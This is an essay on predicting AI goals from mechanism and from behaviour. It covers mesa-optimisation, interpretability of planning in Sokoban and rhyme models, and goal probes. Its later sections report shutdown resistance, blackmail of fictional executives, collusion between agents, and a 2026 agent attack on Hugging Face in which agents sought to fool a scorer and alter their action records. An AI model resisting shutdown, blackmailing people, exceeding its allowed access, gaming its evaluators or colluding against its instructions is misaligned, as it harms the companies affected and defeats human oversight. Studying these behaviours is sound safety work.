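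Someone who took the intentional stance towards the original model would have seen a helpful assistant. After learning about the fine-tuning, they might have predicted a helpful assistant that wrote insecure code. If goals are only summaries of habits, as Belrose and Pope think, it would also have been natural to expect the new habit to appear mostly when somebody asked for code. Under the behavioural selection model, training on the insecure code examples favours neither "write insecure code" nor "harm the user", because both goals would produce those examples.

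The persona account's explanation of emergent misalignment is that a character who gives people insecure code is probably malicious in general. Anthropic presents the account as a good explanation of a number of existing observations. The ideas behind it go back to at least 2022, so somebody could in principle have used them to predict emergent misalignment.

But explaining a result is easier than predicting it. Careless programmers also write insecure code, as do teachers preparing exercises. If the fine-tuned model had stayed friendly, we could have said that it had learned to play one of these roles. To predict the result, we would have needed to know beforehand which character the network would associate with the examples.

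Bad behaviour trained in one area doesn't always spread to others. The behavioural selection post mentions a model studied by Anthropic researchers that cheated when writing code but behaved well in ordinary conversation. A theory of how models generalise should let us predict whether the behaviour will spread.

Developers have begun to explore a technique called inoculation prompting, which both theories recommend. If a reward encourages behaviour that developers normally forbid, they can change the instructions during training to permit it. On the persona account, doing as asked is not a sign of bad character, so the model should learn less about what sort of character it is. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that the model can then follow its instructions and still get the full reward, so training no longer works against the motivation to follow instructions.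 If the technique succeeds, that would support both theories without showing which is right.

Some predictions about simpler systems have succeeded. In 2019, Barnett proposed the game with keys and chests to show that an agent could learn the wrong goal, and Langosco and colleagues later found that it did. Their maze with the cheese in the corner also came from an earlier suggestion, by Evan Hubinger. In both games, the designer chose which two goals training would fail to separate, so there was an obvious candidate for the wrong one. Nobody narrows down the possible goals in this way for a language model trained on much of the internet.

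Shah and colleagues suggest measuring how often this kind of failure happens. Researchers could change, one at a time, features that stayed the same throughout training and record how often the system pursues a different goal. They could also check whether the rate rises or falls in larger models. We could use these results to help predict what happens when some other fixed feature changes, although we would still have to judge whether gaining the power to overrule people is similar enough to the changes already tested.

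## Whether goals can be found inside networks

Researchers could not tell from CoinRun's training levels whether the agent would go for the coin or just run to the right once the coin was moved. In principle, they could have found out before moving it by looking inside the trained network for what was steering the agent. Such detail about mechanism was the first kind of evidence that Shah said could justify a prediction about a novel situation. To use it, researchers need an account of what a goal looks like inside a network, a way to find one, and a reason to think it controls the system's behaviour.

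### Two accounts of what to look for

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The person who designed a bottle cap to keep water in a bottle was an optimiser, but the cap isn't one because it doesn't search for anything.

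Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a network for ones that score well. It may find a network that also works by searching for good options. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and the objective that guides its search the mesa-objective. Developers choose only the training score, not the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people with aims of their own, some of whom decide not to have children.

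Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, and then put it in a maze with blue doors and some red objects. If we could read the agent's mesa-objective and found that it scored plans by whether they ended at something red, we would predict that the agent would head for the red objects, even through an unfamiliar layout. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimiser in new surroundings to serve its mesa-objective more reliably than it serves the training score, because it works out its actions from the mesa-objective. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, which they think is reasonable, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

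Ngo considers the definition a promising start. However, he finds "explicitly represented" hard to apply, since it isn't obvious what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The definition also covers gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network through many small improvements, which is very different from a person making plans. He would look instead for six abilities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. To see what they would predict, imagine that our payments assistant gains the power to remove its own spending limit:

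| Ability | What a system with this ability does | What the assistant might do if it lacked only this ability |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | Fail to realise that the limit applies to its own payments |
| Planning | Considers many courses of action, including long ones | Never consider removing the limit |
| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | Follow a rule against changing settings, whatever the result |
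| Scale | Takes account of distant and long-term effects | Remove the limit for today's invoice, but do nothing to keep it off |
| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | Remove the limit in one conversation and restore it in another |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plans as circumstances change | Give up if the settings page has moved |

We can use these abilities to estimate how far a system might go in pursuing a goal, but we also need to know what the goal is. Ngo notes that a system with all six might never take power from people if its goal were to remain subordinate to them. He can also imagine a language model with none of the six that answers questions no human can. With Hubinger and colleagues' definition, we could make a more specific prediction about the spending limit, but only if the assistant contains a search and an objective that we can read.

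### Plans, goals and control

If we could inspect a delivery robot's memory, we might find a list of the turns it is about to make, which would be a represented plan. We might also find a separately stored address. If changing that address made the robot work out a new list of turns, the address would be a represented goal. We would need more evidence to show that the address governs the robot's behaviour across contexts, for example when its battery is low or when someone orders it to turn back.

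Finding a plan inside a network doesn't guarantee that the network represents a goal, and finding a represented goal doesn't guarantee that it governs behaviour across contexts. A robot can follow a list of turns that somebody else wrote without storing any destination. It can also store an address that has little effect on where it goes when another factor has more influence. The prediction that an AI will resist being switched off requires a goal that governs behaviour across contexts, because resisting would mean pursuing the goal even when it conflicts with what people have told the system to do.

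Researchers can also easily mistake information that a network contains for information that it uses. In CoinRun, for example, the critic's estimates did not make the agent stop at the wall. To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers can change that information and see whether the network's behaviour changes. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests of this kind to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores and stabilises one.

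### A network that plans its moves

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. Its designers had not given it a model of the game or a search procedure.

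The researchers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and which way. A probe might succeed by partly solving the puzzle itself, so the researchers also trained probes on the board alone. The probes that read the network's activity did far better.

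When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met. When a route turned out to be impossible, the network often replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the plan they could read became more accurate.

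To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short one. The researchers then altered the network's activity to mark the squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use, and the start of the long route as its next move. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made random changes of similar size.

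| Layer of the network | Agent walks the long route | Same, with random changes | Agent pushes a box along the long route | Same, with random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

This is good evidence of a represented plan that controls the agent's moves. The evidence for a represented goal comes from unusual levels. The network still formed routes from boxes to targets in levels without the agent, where nothing could push the boxes, and in levels with five or six boxes, although it had trained on four. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network searches for ways to connect boxes with targets. A network that planned only when planning could earn reward would not form a plan in a level without the agent, unless it failed to detect that the agent was missing.

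However, pushing boxes is the only task in Sokoban, so these experiments cannot show whether connecting boxes with targets would still govern the network's behaviour if other tasks were available.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that another network of the same design stores its plans in what amount to maps of the board, each for one direction of movement. A high value on a square of the "right" map means that a box on that square will go right. The network's connections extend each route one square at a time. Walls add negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. If there are two routes for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers erased the values that these maps carried from one step to the next, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did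 the same to the rest of its stored activity.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, and that training can therefore produce an agent that pursues a goal by searching internally. The search is easier to identify than the objective. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, which favoured short solutions, and the network usually chooses them. Yet the values in its maps do not depend on a route's length. Short routes tend to win because the network finishes drawing them sooner. The apparent preference for short routes is a side effect of how the search runs, and no part of the network represents it as an objective. This supports Ngo's worry about requiring an objective to be explicitly represented, even though the network is small and researchers understand its workings unusually well.

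### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models choose one word at a time, but a 2025 Anthropic study found evidence that Claude plans further ahead when writing rhymes. Given a first line ending "had to grab it", Claude completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that words rhyming with "grab it" were already active inside the network at the break between the lines, although the researchers had guessed that the model was writing word by word without much forethought. When the researchers suppressed the planned word at the line break and activated another, the model wrote a line with a different ending. The same change elsewhere in the text had no effect.

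Researchers looked for the same kind of planning in other models in 2026, with mixed results. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that larger models do little planning when they begin the second line. They detect when the line is about to end, then retrieve the rhyme from the first line.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what models represent with what they use. They tested more than ten models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break in a couplet could predict the coming rhyme well. They then replaced the network's activity at the line break with its activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. At the most effective layer, this switched the rhyme in 63% of Gemma-3-27B's completions, though the estimate is rough because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. The replacement had almost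 no effect in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. Those models kept using the last word of the first line, and replacing the activity there did change the rhyme. Judging by the probe alone, all three models would have seemed to have a plan at the line break. Ma and Rui cite earlier work by Maar and colleagues, which found that most open-source models with up to 30 billion parameters rely on the last word of the first line.

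*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which a representation counts as a plan only if it causes both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. In our couplet, the representation of "rabbit" would have to influence the choice of "starving" as well as the last word. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, a model that is about to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, and removing its internal representation of "accountant" changes its output. In couplets, though, even large models seldom plan far ahead.

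These experiments are evidence that some models represent plans. We could also call the rhyme a represented goal, since changing it inside Claude changed how the line ended. But this goal lasts for only one line of verse, and none of the experiments tested whether any goal governs a language model's behaviour across contexts. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

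### Probes for goals

To look for goals directly, researchers can try to train a classifier to distinguish networks that have a goal from networks that don't. Rajcic and Søgaard describe how Xu and Rivera did this by comparing networks trained with sparse scores, given only occasionally, and networks trained with dense scores, given often. Xu and Rivera took sparse scoring to correspond to goal-directedness, assuming that a system which rarely receives a score has to work towards distant results.

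A classifier trained like this might learn only to recognise what kind of training a network had. To show that it detects goal-directedness, researchers would need to test it on networks whose goal-directedness differs from what their training would suggest, such as one that received frequent scores but still pursues distant results. They would also need another way to identify those networks, which brings back the problems with measuring goal pursuit from behaviour.

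Rajcic and Søgaard raise three objections to any probe for goals. One is that a probe doesn't settle which goal we mean. If all its training examples come from tennis players who won easily and quickly, nothing in them determines whether the probe will detect the goal of winning, of winning by a certain margin, or of winning within an hour.

They also argue that different systems could implement the same goal in very different ways, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. To illustrate, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against probes in general, because the tasks were to sort points into groups, which hardly counts as pursuing a goal, and because the classifiers used the networks' weights,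 whereas the Sokoban probes used activity. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of maps and connections in four more Sokoban networks that they had trained separately. Those networks had the same design and played the same game, so this does not show that a probe would work on a different kind of system.

Their remaining objection is that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse could be aware only of looking for something yellow and still be looking for cheese. They also mention El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain activity in mice that tracked progress through a task without encoding any particular goal. If AI systems work like this, a search for a stored goal would fail even in a system that reliably achieves a goal.

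As with the frog that snaps at black dots, knowing what the mouse responds to helps us predict its behaviour more than naming its goal does. Studying the mechanism could therefore settle some questions about which goal a system has, but only where the system itself distinguishes between the possible goals. A mouse that had never needed to separate colour from smell might respond to both together, and then we would find nothing inside it that predicts which one it would follow when they conflict.

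Researchers can also test a detection method by training a model to have a goal they chose, then asking people who don't know the goal to find it. The researchers can check the answer because they know the goal. But a deliberately planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, so success would not guarantee that the method works on ordinary models.

Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe systems in realistic simulations than try to identify a goal. This avoids their objections to probes, but it provides only a record of behaviour, and they acknowledge that it is hard to know how well a simulation matches the real situation.

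### Predictions from mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that knowledge of a mechanism can predict behaviour outside the situations in which researchers identified it. They had seen how their network draws routes, and suspected that it would take whichever route connected first, even if that route was longer. They tested this on a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route. When they started the network with both routes partly drawn and two squares left to draw on each, it took the long one. When they left three squares to draw on the long route and two on the short one, it took the short one. An observer who thought the network wanted to solve levels in as few steps as possible would have wrongly predicted the short route in the first case.

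They also explained a failure on large boards. The network had trained on 10 by 10 grids. It could solve one winding level enlarged to 20 by 20, but not to 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. They saw in its maps that the values faded as a route got longer, so the two ends of the route never joined. If that was the cause, strengthening the connections that maintain the values should help. When they multiplied those weights by 1.2, the network solved the level at 40 by 40.

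Something similar has worked on a small scale in a language model. Researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 found a component that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They also found it active in texts with no explicit sum. In one, the model was completing the year in a journal citation, which required combining the volume number with the year the journal was founded. When the researchers swapped in the component for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as their account implied.

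A sceptic can reply that these successes are limited. In the test with two routes, the researchers had to set up the network's internal state by hand. They already knew that it failed on large boards, so they explained that failure but did not predict it. Their repair was also fragile. Multiplying the weights by 1.4 left the network stuck in a loop on the largest board, and the repaired network still failed on much larger ones. Even in a network this small, they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels that hold its internal state.

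Bush and colleagues' tests with changing walls show that partly understanding a network can lead to wrong predictions. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network found another way round in all five examples. Someone who knew that it searches for routes would have predicted this, and probably also that it would take a shortcut if a wall disappeared. When a wall was removed, the network took the shortcut in three examples and ignored it in the other two. Bush and colleagues suggest that it may treat some routes as finished and stop searching, but they proposed this after seeing the result.

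The experiments on rhyme showed that knowledge of one language model's mechanism may not apply to another. Taufeeque and colleagues add that researchers' explanations of Claude 3.5 Haiku's behaviour hold only for the prompts they studied. An analysis of a network's weights applies to every input, so it could in principle support predictions about situations nobody has seen. In the network Taufeeque and colleagues analysed, the same machinery handles familiar and unfamiliar Sokoban levels because every plan in the game is a path across a grid. But if a language model ever considered disabling its overseers, it might use parts of the network that played no role in any task researchers had analysed.

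## What tests and incidents with current language models show

Shah thought that empirical trends could also justify a prediction about a novel situation. Since 2025, researchers have seen language models get around shutdown, blackmail fictional executives and, in one case, break into a real company's computers. To extrapolate from these cases, we have to decide what the models were trying to do. "It was trying to finish its task" and "it was trying to survive" can fit the same behaviour, but the two explanations lead to different predictions about a model that has already finished its task.

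### Shutdown during a maths test

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model saw a notice that its next request for a problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

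A model that wanted to survive would have a reason to resist, but so would a model that only wanted to finish the problems. At Shah's suggestion, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to separate these explanations. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, describe how they built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five versions:

| Instructions about shutdown | Runs in which Gemini complied immediately |
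|---|---|
| None in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| None in advance, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% isn't comparable with Palisade's figures. Palisade counted only successful sabotage as resistance, whereas the DeepMind team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to save the answers first.

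If Gemini had mainly wanted to survive, it should have resisted most when it faced being wiped, and finishing its work would have given it no reason to accept shutdown. Its behaviour fits a model that wanted to do what the user asked and needed to know which of two conflicting requests mattered more. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs of each.

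Gemini might still have a weak desire to survive that clear instructions override. Rajamanoharan and Nanda think this test can't detect one, because small changes in the wording affect the result so much. A thousand runs without a failure are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, with less success. Thorstad reports that an instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the researchers added that the model should comply even if this interrupted its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over literally everything else. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in their own test and it worked less well than theirs, so at least part of the difference in results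 came from the wording.

One of the Palisade researchers has since said that they and Nanda agree the resistance comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks rather than a general desire to survive. The researcher still thinks we need to understand models' motives, and how training shapes them, much better than we do.

Agreeing on this description isn't enough to predict what models will do in other situations. In a discussion of the DeepMind study, one of its authors distinguished a model that resists shutdown because being shut down would interrupt its current task from a model that training has made generally inclined to preserve itself. The author was much less worried about the first, because developers could tell it that certain limits always override its task.

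A critic replied that arguments from instrumental convergence never depended on a general desire to survive, because a system will resist shutdown in most tasks if it works out in each one that shutdown would get in the way. The critic guessed that the new instructions would stop a model from preventing its own shutdown, but not from pursuing its goal by other unwanted means, such as reporting its user to the government.

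They disagreed about whether people can control a system's goals and limits by writing them down. The experiment gives some support to the view that they can, but only for a limit the researchers already knew was needed. When someone asked whether a general instruction to obey the user's intent would have been enough, the author didn't expect it to be, because the user's intent would be unclear to a model in such a strange situation.

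Thorstad objects to extrapolating from these results to catastrophe, partly because nothing harmful would have happened if the models had kept working. He adds that if people urgently ask a system to shut down, it should take the request as evidence that continuing might have terrible results. This gives the system a reason to comply that the models in the original test did not have. But the system will act on this reason only if it cares enough about what happens to people, which is part of what we want to predict.

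### Blackmail with and without a goal

The desire to finish a task explains less of the model's behaviour in another experiment. In 2025, Anthropic gave a model access to a fictional company's emails. The emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic tested 16 models in scenarios of this kind, and models from every major developer it tested behaved harmfully at least some of the time. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* calls the scenarios artificial stress tests and says the company knew of no such case in real use. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers had deliberately left the models with a choice between failure and harm. Real work usually offers more options, so the results don't show how often a model would face such a choice or whether it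 would look for an alternative.

Anthropic wrote that the behaviour came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of how people react to such wording, reprints this passage. Anthropic's description attributes the harm to a plan but doesn't establish what the plan was meant to achieve.

When the researchers changed the scenario to remove every threat to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly with one exception, according to *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*. When they gave the models no goal and left only the threat of replacement, most models still resorted to blackmail, even though the emails described the replacement as having the same goals and performing better.

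Some models reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted the claims about the replacement, and some simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes. A further possibility is that the models were playing the character that the plot seemed to call for, as Shanahan and colleagues' account would suggest. These explanations lead to different predictions about two variations on the scenario:

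| Explanation of the blackmail | The model can verify that its replacement would serve the company better | The same threat and affair appear among months of dull correspondence |
|---|---|---|
| It wants to survive | Blackmail | Blackmail |
| It wants to protect the company | No blackmail | Blackmail, if it distrusts the replacement |
| It plays the part that the story suggests | Blackmail, if the story still reads like a thriller | Probably no blackmail |

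Researchers would have to run the variations to learn which description to extrapolate from, because a high rate of blackmail in the original scenario fits every row of this table equally well.

### The lesson from apes

Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, think researchers have been too quick to choose between such explanations. They compare research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". By 1978, many researchers expected to talk to apes soon.

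The psychologist Herb Terrace had shared this hope, but when he recorded the sessions with his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the signs they wanted. Nim's most famous sentence was 16 signs long and just repeated requests for an orange. A simpler explanation than grammar was that he had learned to keep signing until somebody gave him food. Someone who thought Nim had learned grammar might have expected him to describe yesterday's walk, but the simpler explanation predicted more requests for fruit.

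Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in AI research, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and failure to consider mundane explanations. They also distinguish what a model can do (its capability) from what it tends to do without being asked (its propensity). In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs, and it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism that stood in the way. In another, models playing chess against a much stronger program sometimes altered the board, especially after reading that they could not win by normal play. These experiments show that the models were capable of these actions, but much of the motive came from the instructions.

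The criticism applies to some studies more than others. The DeepMind team varied the instructions, tested a mundane explanation and included a version with no conflict between task and shutdown, much as Summerfield and colleagues recommend. Anthropic also ran versions without threats.

Terrace's explanation settled whether Nim had learned language, but a mundane explanation of a model's behaviour doesn't show that the model is safe. If a model disables oversight because its instructions overemphasised a goal, the oversight is still disabled, and a careless customer could write similar instructions. Summerfield and colleagues accept that scheming is possible in theory, partly because developers can reward the wrong thing and partly because models learn from human writing that contains plenty of schemes. Their criticism matters most when we want to know what a model will do without instructions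 that overemphasise a goal.

They also warn against treating a model's written reasoning as a reliable record of its motives. In one study, researchers added hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. The hints often changed the models' answers, but the models mentioned relying on them in only 20–30% of cases. This weakens Anthropic's evidence about strategic reasoning and the DeepMind team's evidence that Gemini wanted to finish its task. However, the DeepMind team also showed experimentally that changing the supposed cause changed the behaviour.

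### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident of July 2026 occurred while OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents (models that can use a computer to carry out tasks) on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. The test was not designed to see whether AI systems would misbehave. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of hidden data as proof. An estimated 30–40% of these programs could not be broken into that way, so many agents had impossible tasks.

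OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an investigation it carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research.

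Forlini (2026) called the event a "rogue AI attack" in the headline *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Neither description identifies what the agents were trying to achieve.

Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had found a way to work out the hidden data for any of their tasks. If they had wanted only the answers, they could have submitted them and stopped. They carried on because they thought an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. They hoped to find out from Hugging Face's files how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

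OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, and the agents could have got full marks immediately. An observer who knew how the scoring worked and had correctly guessed that the agents wanted to pass would therefore have made the wrong prediction. Dennett's procedure requires a special story to explain each false belief. Here, the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected OpenAI to score them as the paper described.

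METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Most had several apparent reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore whatever opportunities arose | 44 |
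| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the practice program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60 of these agents seemed to be mainly after information about the scorer, and about 30 after solutions or records. METR found the two motives hard to tell apart and didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and noticed that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. The ape researchers had a similar problem. The researcher who trained Koko, a gorilla, called herself Koko's mother, and colleagues regularly accused her of reading too much into Koko's signs.

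The wish to pass doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks in order to get information for the others, and one described doing so as altruistic. We could summarise their motives in at least three ways, which lead to different predictions about what an agent would do after passing its own task:

| What the agent wants | It passes, but other agents still need help | It passes, and the other agents ask it to give up its access |
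|---|---|---|
| To pass its own task | Stops | Has no reason to refuse |
| To help the other agents | Continues | Gives it up |
| To have access and power for their own sake | Helps only if this gains it more | Tries to keep it |

There is some evidence against the last description. An agent that had organised much of the earlier work seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once the others found no connection between it and their tasks, though its run may have ended. One researcher also noted that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they helped one another, but METR did not investigate this.

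Fortune (2026) reported that University of California researchers found models sometimes acted to protect other models, which the researchers called peer preservation. The models might have been imitating human loyalty, or they might have had a general aversion to harming others or something like solidarity with other AI systems. A model motivated by solidarity would protect another model over a person if it had to choose, but one with a general aversion to harm might not.

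### Knowing that it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it might change how the model behaves. Summerfield and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models read records of conversations and judged whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. The models could often tell the difference when asked, but this result does not show how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

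In the original version of the DeepMind shutdown experiment, Gemini failed to comply immediately in 93% of runs, and in a third of those its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. When the instructions told it in advance to allow shutdown, it failed to comply in only 16% of runs, but its reasoning raised that possibility in 89% of those. The share of all runs in which it both raised the possibility and failed to comply fell from about 31% to 14%. The researchers reported the frequency of this suspicion only for runs in which Gemini failed to comply, so we can't tell how much the suspicion contributed to its behaviour.

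Gemini received very easy maths problems followed by a dramatic shutdown warning, and it sometimes concluded that the test required it to get around the shutdown. One of the team compared its position to an escape room. If you found the key to the next door and a voice announced that taking it would end the game, you might assume that the announcement was part of the puzzle.

Gemini may have behaved worse because it suspected a test, whereas the usual worry is that suspicion makes a model behave better. So we can't correct test results simply by assuming that a model would be a little more dangerous in real use. We would need to know what the model thinks the tester wants and whether it would try to provide it.

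The usual worry, that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, is still serious. A model might misbehave in 1% of the situations it believes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognised none of 1,000 tests, it would almost certainly misbehave in at least one. If it recognised 990 of them, it would have about a 90% chance of misbehaving in none. In a million real conversations that it believed to be real, it would misbehave about 10,000 times.

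Developers can try to make tests more realistic, but a more capable model may also be better at detecting what is missing from them. An opportunity to take power from people would be especially hard to fake convincingly, because a system able to use it would probably understand a good deal about its surroundings and could treat the opportunity's sudden appearance as evidence of a test. The system could then distinguish tests from deployment in exactly the cases where we most want to predict its behaviour.

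The agents in the Hugging Face incident knew they were being scored but still misbehaved. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. Wherever METR saw them explain why, their aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. They didn't seem to expect the scorer to read their reasoning, and they didn't try to disguise it. We therefore know more about their motives than we would if they had been trying to deceive human investigators. Other systems may disguise their reasoning.

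### Predictions made in advance

In a small example from the DeepMind study, researchers correctly predicted new behaviour from a goal. They concluded from Gemini's reasoning that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. If so, it should accept a shutdown that came after it had finished, and it did. They also reasoned that a drive to survive would be most likely to appear when they threatened to wipe Gemini, but none appeared.

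The team's clearer instructions also worked on two OpenAI models. This is better evidence than their success with Gemini, because the team had revised the wording after seeing how Gemini failed. However, one team member was surprised that the instructions worked so well, and every version of the test still gave the models a series of maths problems.

If we had applied the description that worked in that study, "it does what the user asked as well as it can", to the version of Anthropic's test without an assigned goal, we would probably have predicted no blackmail, and been wrong about most of the models. We should therefore be quite uncertain when we apply a description of one model in one test to other models in other tests. The wrong prediction doesn't refute the explanation of Gemini's behaviour, because the two studies used different models and situations.

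The Hugging Face incident surprised even someone who had studied AI risk for years. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had got badly wrong when she joined METR's investigation. She had expected:

- a few agents, when there were hundreds
- little or no deliberate communication between separate agents, when they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files
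- an attempt to steal answers, when the agents mostly wanted to understand the scorer
- less willingness to make sacrifices for one another
- no sophisticated attempts to alter the records of what they had done.

She already knew that an attack had taken place, so she was guessing its details, not forecasting a new event. Even so, her mistake about the answers shows that a well-informed observer can attribute a plausible goal to an AI and still guess wrong. Assuming that the agents wanted to pass the test would have been more accurate, but she would also have needed to know how they thought OpenAI scored it.

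Other predictions remain untested. The critic of the DeepMind study predicted that instructions about shutdown wouldn't prevent other unwanted behaviour, and one of the researchers expected stronger resistance if a model's goal came from training rather than from its instructions. In August 2026, Cotra predicted that within six months, leading AI agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. This prediction is about capability, so it could come true without any agent attempting such an operation.

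These cases are too few and too different to yield a success rate. To build a useful record, researchers would need to write down, before each test, which goal they attribute to the model and what they expect it to do in a specific new setting. They would also need to publish the predictions that failed.

### How much closer to the catastrophic case

The Hugging Face incident makes it harder to dismiss the earlier evidence by arguing that models pursue goals in harmful ways only when researchers write scenarios that encourage it. The company was real, and no experimenter had steered the agents towards attacking it. The agents gained powers that OpenAI had not meant to give them, and used those powers to serve a goal that conflicted with their instructions.

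The agents also generally knew that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found between three and six agents that considered telling a person what was happening, but none did. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message system for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. Someone who had watched the same models work alone might have had little reason to expect this.

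Ethical concerns occasionally changed what the agents did. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another continued to use its access to Hugging Face but avoided deleting or restarting the company's machines. A third proposed to the other agents that it email a researcher to ask for data, but dropped the idea when one of them objected that this would be manipulative.

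These examples could support different predictions about how AI systems would behave when the stakes are higher. Thorstad thinks a system that doesn't always do what people want is very different from one that would cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning. As an analogy, he says that his dog sometimes disobeys him, but he doesn't expect it to eat him. An agent whose concern about harm grows with the amount of harm might join an attack on a company but refuse to take part in anything that could kill people.

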